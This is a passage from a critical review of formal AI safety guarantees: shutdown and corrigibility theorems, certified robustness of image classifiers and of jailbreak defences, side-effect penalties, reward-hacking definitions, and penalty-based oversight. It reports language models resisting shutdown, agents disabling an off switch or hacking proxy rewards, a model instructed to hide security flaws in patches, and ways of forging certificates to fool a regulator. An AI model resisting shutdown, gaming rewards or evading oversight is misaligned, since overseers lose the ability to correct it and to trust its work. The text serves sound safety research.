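Pr(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where failure means acting or switching off without approval, lying, or having an avoidable impact. ε_model is the largest error in the learned reward, ε_ctrl is how far the agent falls short of the best policy, and the Δs are the margins by which safe behaviour beats each kind of failure. The weights above give margins of 1, 3 and 1. If the agent plans perfectly and its reward is never wrong by more than 0.01, the chance of failure is at most about 9%.

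The result for many rounds depends on a discount factor γ, which is the value of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. Each margin must be greater than

2Mγ/(1 − γ)

where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ and the αs are the weights. Nayebi says that this is possible for γ below 1/3 at best, but the conditions are stricter than that. The margin for low impact is less than α₄, while M is more than 4α₄ because the three weights above α₄ are larger. So γ must be below 1/9, whereas developers often use values around 0.99. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. However, a cap of K on each round's total reward limits any margin to 2K, and once γ reaches 1/2 the margin would have to exceed at least 2K.

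Even with a small γ, the bound soon becomes useless. Over T rounds it contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

which exceeds 400 million after ten rounds if γ is below 1/9. The guarantee of net benefit to the human is weaker still. It requires the agent's expected usefulness, in its worst safe round, to be at least B, the maximum possible. Even then, the formula permits no error at all.

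Obedience alone does not make an assistant beneficial. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) prove that the expected benefit is not negative if the assistant obeys, the human orders a shutdown whenever continuing looks worse, and shutting down immediately does no expected harm. In Nayebi's example, an obedient assistant proposes an action worth −2, and the action goes ahead because the overseer approves everything.

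Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For a limited number of steps, the paper offers a test that estimates the chance of a violation from many simulations. The paper defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation in that period, but the test passes any agent whose estimated chance is below 25%, so an agent that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs could easily pass.

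### Newer versions and today's language models

Papers from 2026 differ on which requirements to keep. Nayebi (2026) restates all five. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, drops the ban on seeking shutdown and makes shutdown the AI system's main goal. The system works in a weak sandbox inside a much stronger one, with its off switch between the two. If it becomes capable enough to escape the weak sandbox, it should switch itself off. Otherwise, it works on a secondary task.

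Conitzer shows informally that developers following this plan would never create a dangerous system, given four strong assumptions. The first is that every dangerous level of ability is preceded by a level sufficient to escape the inner sandbox. The second is that developers test a system whose ability falls between those two levels before building anything stronger. The third is that this system presses the switch immediately, and the fourth is that the developers then stop. The fourth depends on the developers, who might instead strengthen the inner sandbox and continue. Conitzer lists the assumptions to show how hard a foolproof design would be, and warns against false confidence in the method.

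*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) narrows the problem to cases in which the system would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. In those cases, the system should shut down on request and not try to prevent the request, but it may encourage one. Thorstad argues that theorems predicting resistance to shutdown don't show that even this narrower requirement is difficult to meet. One of them, by Thornley, concerns an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that an urgent request to stop is evidence of danger and should change what a reasonable agent expects. This is a good reply if the agent interprets the request correctly, but Carey's faulty assistant doesn't.

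Thorstad also examines a drawback of a proposal by Thornley and others to train agents to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin before shutdown, or 100 if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An agent trained this way chooses at random and averages about 50 coins. It still gets the maximum score for "usefulness" in Cullen and colleagues' experiments, because their measure compares the agent only with others that run for the same time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not what people ordinarily mean by usefulness.

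A more basic objection is that today's language models may not resemble the agents in any of these theorems. Conitzer points out that a goal stated in a prompt is only one influence on a model's output. A model trained to finish every task might complete its secondary task before shutting down, even if the prompt gives shutdown priority. Thorstad criticises a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar for assuming that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Language models generalise to new situations much better than that assumption implies.

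In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad discusses, three language models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs, continuing to solve maths problems after learning that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The GPT-5 and o3 results look more like confusion about instructions than like a fixed goal that shutdown would block.

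If the objection is right, it weakens the reassuring theorems as much as the alarming ones. Nayebi suggests ways to apply the five objectives to language models, such as measuring deference by the probability of a token that stops the output, and truthfulness by tests of factual accuracy. But the theorem defines deference as waiting for approval and truthfulness as saying nothing false about the actual state of the world. A model could score well on both measurements and still act without permission or send a false message in a situation the tests don't cover.

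## Attack experiments on certified image classifiers

The shutdown theorems describe imagined agents. Robustness certificates describe real classifiers, so researchers can attack a certified system and count what happens.

The attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. For example, faint noise added to a photograph of a panda made a network label it a gibbon. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) identifies a common reason why early defences failed. Attackers usually find a suitable change by following the network's gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the output. Some defences only made the gradient useless, so standard attacks failed although adversarial examples still existed. Seven of nine uncertified defences at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, relied on this effect, which attackers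 can circumvent. A certificate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the attacker searches.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues certify a classifier's label for an image in five steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on all the copies.
3. Return the most common label.
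4. From the counts, calculate a cautious estimate p of the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.
5. If p is above ½, certify the radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity has a 99% chance of being less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and 99% agreement, the radius is about 1.16, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

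Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. If 99% of those copies agree, the cautious estimate is about 98.9%, which lowers the radius slightly to 1.15. Even if all the copies agree, the radius is only about 1.9.

To see why the formula works, suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance d. The noise is now centred on a different point, so the label may become less common among the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues worked out how far its probability could fall for the least favourable classifier that still gives the label with probability p at the original image. With two possible labels, that classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, and the probability falls to

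Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

In the example, the probability starts at 99% and is still at least 91% at a distance of 0.5 and 63% at a distance of 1. It can't fall to 50% before a distance of 1.16, so the majority label can't change within that distance. The proof requires no assumptions about the classifier, so the method works for networks too large to analyse directly.

More noise allows larger radii but also hides more of the image. On ImageNet, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 reduced ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. Only 12% of images had a correct label with a certified radius of 3. A certificate with a radius of 1 does not even cover changing every colour value in a 224 × 224 image by one brightness level out of 255, which amounts to a distance of about 1.5.

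### True certificates on wrong labels

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, altered images by more than the certified distance while keeping them natural to the eye. The smoothed classifiers mislabelled the altered images and certified the wrong labels. One classifier labelled a black swan as a hook. With σ = 0.5, the mean certified radii were:

| | Untouched images | Altered images |
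|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.38 |

Anyone who used the radius to decide how far to trust a label would have trusted the altered CIFAR-10 images more than the real ones. On ImageNet, a small radius would have given some warning. The paper says that altered images received larger radii on average, but its ImageNet figures show this only at σ = 0.25, where the average was 0.31 for altered images and 0.30 for real ones. However, the ImageNet attack tried only a small sample of the possible wrong labels, so a fuller search might have produced larger radii.

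Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks with another kind of certificate, based on calculating how far a small change in the pixels could shift the numbers in each layer. At the larger of two settings, nine small networks correctly labelled and certified an average of 28% of untouched images, and mislabelled and certified 33% of the altered ones.

As far as anyone knows, every certificate in these experiments was true. Each guaranteed that no image within a certain distance of the *altered* image would get a different label, and the original image was outside that distance. The position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025) points out that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label, whether or not the current label is right. Its example is a hypothetical classifier that ignores the image and gives the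 same label 75% of the time. With σ = 0.5, smoothing would certify that label at a radius of 0.34 for every possible image, although on CIFAR-10 it would be right only one time in ten.

Certificates can even help attackers, because they show where a label can't change. In an earlier paper, *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this information to find adversarial examples with a median perturbation over 10% smaller than comparable attacks produced. They recommend keeping certificates confidential, along with the probabilities from which an attacker could reconstruct them. This is sensible for security, but people who use the classifier can't be reassured by a certificate they aren't allowed to see.

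### Changes that should have altered the label

A classifier can also keep its label after a picture has been changed to show something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this excessive invariance in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They studied MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured each change by the largest shift in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One network came with a proof that it would classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly even if an attacker shifted every pixel by up to 0.4.

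Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within that limit to make them look like other digits. A program made 100 of the altered images, and one of the researchers made 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. At least 70% of labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

The network gave the original label to 96% of the program's images, but its labels matched the human labellers' on only 63% of them. On the handmade images, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct. However, it assumes that a digit remains the same digit when its pixels shift by up to 0.4, and the human labellers saw a different digit in many of the altered images.

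Training a network to resist small changes seems to cause some of this. When changes were limited to 0.3, an undefended network gave the new, correct label to 33% of the digits that people read differently after the change, while a network trained to resist changes of that size gave it to none. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the problem by also training networks on slightly rotated and shifted digits, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

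A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but the paper proves that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the images perfectly. Suppose a measure put every picture of a digit closer to all other pictures of that digit than to a picture of any other digit. Anyone could then classify a new picture without error by taking one example of each digit and choosing the nearest.

The problem is less urgent for photographs. In one ImageNet example, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, which took a change of length 19, far beyond the radii that Cohen and colleagues certified. But a much smaller change can cover a small object, and the danger grows as researchers certify larger radii.

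### The defenders' reply

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certificates by setting out exactly what a certificate guarantees. A certificate alone does not guarantee that the label is correct, so before deployment researchers report *verified accuracy*, which counts a test image only if its label is both correct and certified. The ImageNet figures from Cohen and colleagues are verified accuracies, so certified mistakes don't inflate them.

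After deployment, nobody has the correct labels to check the classifier's output against. A certificate guarantees that an attacker who altered the image by no more than the certified distance has not changed the label the classifier gives it. If the classifier would have mislabelled the original image, it gives the altered one the same wrong label.

This answers Ghiasi and colleagues, whose changes exceeded the certified distance. But real attackers have no reason to stay within that distance. Mangal and colleagues themselves cite patches that make a vision system classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They regard resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters. This seems right, since a classifier that fails on changes nobody can see is unfit for such uses. However, a buyer told that a product has a "certified defence" may expect much more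 than this minimum.

The results on handwritten digits are harder to answer. Mangal and colleagues prove that no attacker within the distance limit can push expected accuracy below the verified accuracy, but only if no change within that limit alters the *true* label. They consider this assumption mild, partly because images with different labels in standard datasets tend to be well separated. But that evidence doesn't show how people would label altered images that lie between those in the dataset, such as a 3 that someone has turned into a 5. For the MNIST network, the assumption is false at a limit of 0.4, and so is the accuracy guarantee. The assumption may well hold at smaller limits, but checking this would require asking people to label the altered images.

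Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other security measures, and they warn of "security theater". This is plausible but still mainly a prediction, since they also call for research into how users understand certificates.

### Rounding errors

The certificates discussed so far misled people even though they were true. A certificate can also be false because of rounding. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually store numbers to a fixed number of binary digits and round off the rest.

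Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, demonstrate this with a classifier that takes a single number x and returns 1 if

(x − a) + a = x

and 0 otherwise, with a fixed at 210/255, or about 0.82. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds. On a computer, the subtraction can lose the last digits of x, and the equation fails. It nearly always holds, though, if x was itself produced by adding noise to a, because the rounding has then already happened.

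With σ = 0.5, almost all noisy copies of a get the label 1, and smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26. The number 0 is well inside this radius, but only 46% of its noisy copies get the label 1, so its majority label is 0. The proof assumes that noise around two nearby points produces mostly the same numbers, so the classifier can't tell the points apart. But rounding leaves a trace of the starting point in each noisy number, and this classifier detects it.

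Voráček and Hein used the same trick to build an image classifier that correctly labeled 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two classes, with a certified radius of 3. Yet every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Voráček and Hein also describe how a dishonest company could hide such a classifier inside an ordinary one to deceive a regulator who uses a known test set, much as car makers cheated in emissions tests.

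For the ordinary classifiers they tested, the false assumption made little difference. They devised a corrected form of smoothing that takes almost no extra time on images, and its certificates were very similar to the uncorrected ones. The example therefore shows that someone could forge certificates, but it is not evidence that existing ones are badly wrong. Since the correction adds so little time, a regulator could reasonably require it.

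Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found violations of certified guarantees in models that were not built to fail. They searched just inside the certified radius around each image for a changed image that the model labels differently. On a neural network for MNIST, they succeeded for up to 15% of the images they tried, whereas the rate would have been zero if the certificates were valid. They got that figure by measuring the size of each change with ordinary rounded arithmetic. When they used a strict upper bound on the size instead, they still succeeded for some images, but less often.

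In some of these violations, the change is smaller than the radius only in the 13th decimal place, so an attacker gains almost nothing. But the error depends on the model and the data, and Jin and colleagues showed that subtracting a safety margin of 0.1 from the radius isn't always enough. They recommend interval arithmetic, in which the computer keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, so the certified radius is never too large.

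Programs that check networks directly, without random noise, can fail in the same way. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that disproved such a program's claims about an already trained network. As with the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the fault lay in something the proof took for granted, in this case that rounding would not affect the result. Rounding is the easiest failure in this section to repair, because researchers can describe the error exactly and bound it.

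### Other kinds of change, and language models

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees doesn't change the label people would give it, but it changes almost every pixel, so an ordinary certificate doesn't cover it. Mangal and colleagues describe certifying a range of angles instead of a distance between pixels. The same approach works for other changes that a few numbers can describe. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends smoothing to combinations of different kinds of change. Each extension covers specific changes that ordinary certificates miss, but its designers must still list the changes that matter.

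Language models need different methods. The fastest certificates for images depend on a limit to how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes, and the standard attention layers in language models have no such limit. Researchers have therefore adapted smoothing to text. For example, *CluCERT* (2025) combines smoothing with a step that removes noise.

The SmoothLLM method provided the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it should refuse. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states that the guarantee assumes an attack fails whenever at least k characters of the attacker's text have changed.

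*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the original assumption, that an attack always fails once at least k characters change, rarely holds in practice. Attacks' success rate falls gradually as more characters change, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. Suppose SmoothLLM makes ten copies of a prompt with at least k changes in each, and resists the attack if at least five copies produce a safe response. Under the original assumption, it always resists. If the attack still works on 30% of such copies, the chance of resisting is about 95%, and if it works on half of them, about 62%.

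The paper replaces the original assumption with a weaker one, that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed. The weaker assumption is more realistic, but the evidence for it comes from two known attack methods, and an ε measured for those may not hold for new ones.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) instead certifies how many tokens (words or parts of words) an attacker can edit without changing a "safe" or "harmful" label. The method labels copies of the prompt, each of which keeps only a random selection of the tokens that carry the prompt's meaning. Suppose there are 100 such tokens, each copy keeps 10, and an attacker edits 5. About 58% of the copies then contain none of the edits, so the edits can change at most 42% of the labels. If more than 92% of the copies of the original prompt are labeled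 "harmful", most copies of the edited prompt will be too.

The drawback is that the classifier must label each copy using only a tenth of those tokens. If each copy kept 30, the classifier would have more information, but only 16% of copies would avoid all five edits, and no level of agreement would be enough for a certificate.

This guarantee needs no assumption about how attacks behave, but it has the same two weaknesses as the certificates for images. An attacker who rephrases the whole prompt edits far more tokens than the certificate covers. A single edit can also change what a prompt asks for. If a classifier correctly labels a request to help "prevent a burglary" as safe, and certifies that label against one edit, it must also label a request to help "plan a burglary" as safe.

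## Experiments with side-effect penalties and definitions of reward hacking

Designers usually reward an AI agent for doing its task and leave out nearly everything else they care about. A robot that earns points for carrying a box across a room loses nothing if it breaks a vase on the way. Nobody can list every kind of damage in advance, so some researchers subtract a general side-effect penalty for changing the world. At each step the agent then receives

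task reward − β × d(s, s′)

where s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures the difference, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, but the seconds saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treated the baseline and the measure of a side-effect penalty as separate choices. They trained agents with many combinations of the two in gridworlds (simulated worlds of a few squares). Some penalties caused worse behaviour than no penalty.

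### Baselines and measures of difference

The researchers compared three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as the agent first found it.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action. To catch delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt, the researchers also simulate what would follow if the agent then did nothing.

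Two of their three measures use reachability. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y, and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives lower values when the journey takes longer.) The simplest measure, unreachability, is 1 − R(s; s′), which depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Relative reachability instead considers every possible state x of the world and averages the loss over all |S| of them:

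d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose a room contains three vases, and the agent can break vases but not mend them. Each vase is either intact or broken, so there are eight possible states, all reachable while the vases are intact. After breaking one vase, the agent can reach only the four states in which that vase is broken, so the relative reachability penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. After breaking all three, it can reach only one state, and the penalty is 7/8. The unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases, so it gives an agent that has broken one vase no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability is only a limited improvement, because with 100 vases the penalty is still 0.5 for breaking one and just under 1 for breaking all of them.

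The third measure is attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues proposed. It uses a list of other goals the agent might have had, and averages how much the best achievable score on each has changed, up or down.

### Three small worlds and an off switch

Krakovna and colleagues trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and repeated the training 20 times. They judged the agents by a hidden score for doing the task in the way the designers wanted. The table shows which tests each combination failed:

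| | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Box | Box, and Vase if discounted | Box |
| Relative reachability | Sushi | Vase, except in one version | none |
| Attainable utility | Sushi | Vase, at least some of the time | none |

In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, and the agent only has to reach a certain square. Agents with the starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would irreversibly change the starting state. The inaction baselines prevent this interference, because the person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. The unreachability penalty also passed this test with the starting-state baseline, but only because the belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the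 agent's choices.

In the Vase world, a vase will fall off the end of a belt and break unless the agent removes it. With the inaction baseline, most agents removed the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. They did this because the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. The stepwise baseline solves the problem by penalising the rescue only once, when it happens. One version of relative reachability also avoided the problem with the inaction baseline. It was undiscounted and counted only losses of reachability, so it did not penalise removing the vase, which the agent can reverse.

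In the Box world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or a slightly longer route by pushing it to one side. Neither push is strictly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The unreachability measure therefore gives both pushes the maximum penalty, and agents using it took the shortest route with every baseline. Agents using the other two measures took the longer route.

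Without any penalty, agents scored 0.8 out of 1 in the Sushi world and 0.98 in the Vase world, so the penalties caused the bad behaviour in those two worlds. An agent needed a penalty to behave well only in the Box world.

A further test gave agents a chance to disable an off switch that would have stopped them before they reached the goal. One version of relative reachability had passed all three earlier tests with the inaction baseline, but it disabled the switch. Versions that penalise gains as well as losses did not disable it, but they fail the Vase test with that baseline and discourage an agent from improving anything. Krakovna and colleagues had no results of their own for the stepwise baseline on this test.

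### What the tests left out

Krakovna and colleagues describe avoiding these behaviours as a bare minimum and don't claim to have solved the problem. One difficulty is that both inaction baselines treat doing nothing as harmless, but an agent driving along a winding road would crash if it did nothing. The stepwise baseline wouldn't penalise this agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

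Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a case in which an agent should undo one of its own actions. The agent opens the front door on its way to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door and never reverses the penalty, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it. A later proposal by Krakovna and others returns to the inaction baseline and keeps rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

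A larger change can also be less harmful than a smaller one. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. If one process produces a tonne of poison and another produces three tonnes of oxygen, the penalty is lower for the poison. Adjusting β doesn't help, because a weight high enough to prevent the poison shuts the plant down. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats a more extreme example from Armstrong, in which an AI system slightly disturbs the Earth's motion. Over a billion years this shifts the planets' orbits, displacing so much mass that killing everyone would count as a trivial change by comparison.

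Penalties defined on the agent's own abilities can also miss what agents it creates may do. The same concern led Soares and colleagues to require that successors accept shutdown. Fuller definitions reduce the problem by measuring the state of the world, so a change counts no matter who makes it. Someone must then decide which features of the world matter, as the orbit example shows.

Choosing β was also easier in the experiments than it would be in practice. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each combination and kept the one with the best hidden score. A designer who had that score could train the agent on it directly. Without the score, the obvious method is to start with a high β and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues point out that a single step down might take the agent from doing nothing to causing harm.

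Recent experiments show the same tension between safety and usefulness. In *RLVP* (2026), training on a penalty alone, with no outcome reward, reduced task success to zero in every run. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a penalty for language-model agents that did each other favours, some of which could harm a team that wasn't present. The penalty reduced the share of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours (70.5% instead of 77.5%). This penalty targeted a harm the researchers had already identified, so the result is weak evidence that a general measure of change would work.

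### A definition that almost every reward fails

A side-effect penalty is an attempt to repair an incomplete reward. Other researchers have tried to define when an incomplete reward is dangerous. In reward hacking, a system scores well on a stand-in for the goal, called a proxy, and badly on the goal itself. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁ be the true reward that a policy (a complete rule for how the agent behaves) earns on average, and J₂ its proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

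J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward, and the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. It gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen, but it never ranks a plan above one that is better for the owner.

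That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward from 0.9 to 1 but lowers the value to the owner from 1.9 to 1, so the proxy is hackable.

Similar pairs of policies exist for almost any proxy, because average reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If two rewards have genuinely different weights, they disagree about some small change in those frequencies. Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent can vary its action probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This remains true even among policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy. Useful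 unhackable proxies do exist if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies.

A constant proxy, which gives the same reward whatever the agent does, meets the definition of unhackable but is useless. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable partly because it gives no credit for solving climate change, but a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately imperfect proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. A designer could not have used the definition to predict which five.

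### A definition based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under ordinary behaviour. Their definition therefore starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

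In their traffic simulation, an agent controls a few autonomous cars among many human drivers. The goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally. The trained agent blocked the on-ramps, which let cars on the highway go faster while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prevent this by penalising departures from the base policy. They proved that

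true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where the gains are improvements over the base policy in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. An agent that spends 10% of its time in a situation where human drivers spend 0.1% adds about 10 to χ². If r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. A proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees no improvement.

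The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better:

| | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |
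| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone led to hacking in all five environments, while training with the penalty improved on the base policy in all five. In the pandemic simulation, though, the improvement was only about a ninth of that from training on the true reward. The table also shows the best penalty weight for each environment, which the researchers chose using the true reward, much as Krakovna and colleagues chose β.

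For the chatbot, the "true" reward was also a stand-in: the score from a larger model trained to predict human preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it because they found that a chatbot could hack it too.

The insulin simulation shows why the penalty has to cover situations as well as actions. Chatbot developers usually penalise changes in the probability of each action. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step incurs only a small penalty of this kind, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. With a penalty on actions alone, the agent did no better than the base policy.

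The correlation does not cover situations that never arise under the base policy, so a proxy with r = 0.99 could still reward a disaster in one of them. The theorem excludes policies that enter such situations, but Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method sometimes entered them anyway. The network that estimates χ² had received too little training to detect when this happened.

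Liu and colleagues trained that network for longer, and trained agents to do well under the worst true reward consistent with a given r. Their agents had better worst-case results than those trained with the earlier method, but these results exclude runs that entered situations the base policy never visits, where the definition gives no protection. Liu and colleagues separately reported how common such situations were.

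The threshold is also a weakness, because an agent that does at least as well as the base policy doesn't count as "reward hacking", however bad that policy is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition to prove that its corrected rewards are not hackable, so its guarantee has the same limit.

Falling below the threshold also doesn't show how serious the failure is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose measuring severity on a scale with two fixed points. One is the value of the future if nobody deploys the agent. The other is the value of a future unrelated to human preferences, such as one in which each state of the world is drawn at random. If these values are 100 and 0, an agent that breaks a vase might leave the value at 99.9, while one that undoes most of what people have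 built might leave it at 10. The scale is meant for theoretical work, since nobody could calculate the two values for the real world.

### A penalty with a guaranteed violation rate

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight of a penalty while the agent is working. Several overseers, such as small language models, score each action that the agent proposes and also score a safe default, such as doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the default's, an idea adapted from attainable utility. The agent takes the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty. The system then learns whether the action was a violation (ℓ = 1) or not (ℓ = 0), and changes the weight:

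new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the target violation rate and η is a step size. With a target of 5%, one violation raises λ as much as 19 safe actions lower it. Above some level λ̄, the penalty always outweighs usefulness and the agent takes only the default. Since violations then stop, λ can't keep rising, and Overman and Bayati prove that over the first T actions

violation rate ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

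where λ₀ is the starting weight. With α = 5%, λ̄ = 3, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, the limit is 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.1% after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 software issues. Half the time, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch using ten calls. The least thorough patch was the default.

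| Target | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Default only | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rates are close to their targets, but this is not evidence that the overseers can recognise a flaw. Even if the overseers' scores were random, violations would raise λ until the agent fell back on the default. Someone could also ignore the overseers, pick the most thorough patch for a random 9% of issues and use the default for the rest. That would give about 5% flawed patches and solve about 13.5% of issues, only two fewer of the 300 issues than the method solved at the 5% target.

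The overseers seem to have been more useful in a text adventure game with ethical choices. With a target of 15%, the agent's violation rate was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without a penalty, and the agent earned about as much reward.

The guarantee limits only the average rate, so Overman and Bayati recommend separate monitoring for rare catastrophes. They also assume the default is always safe, which is false for the agent on the winding road.

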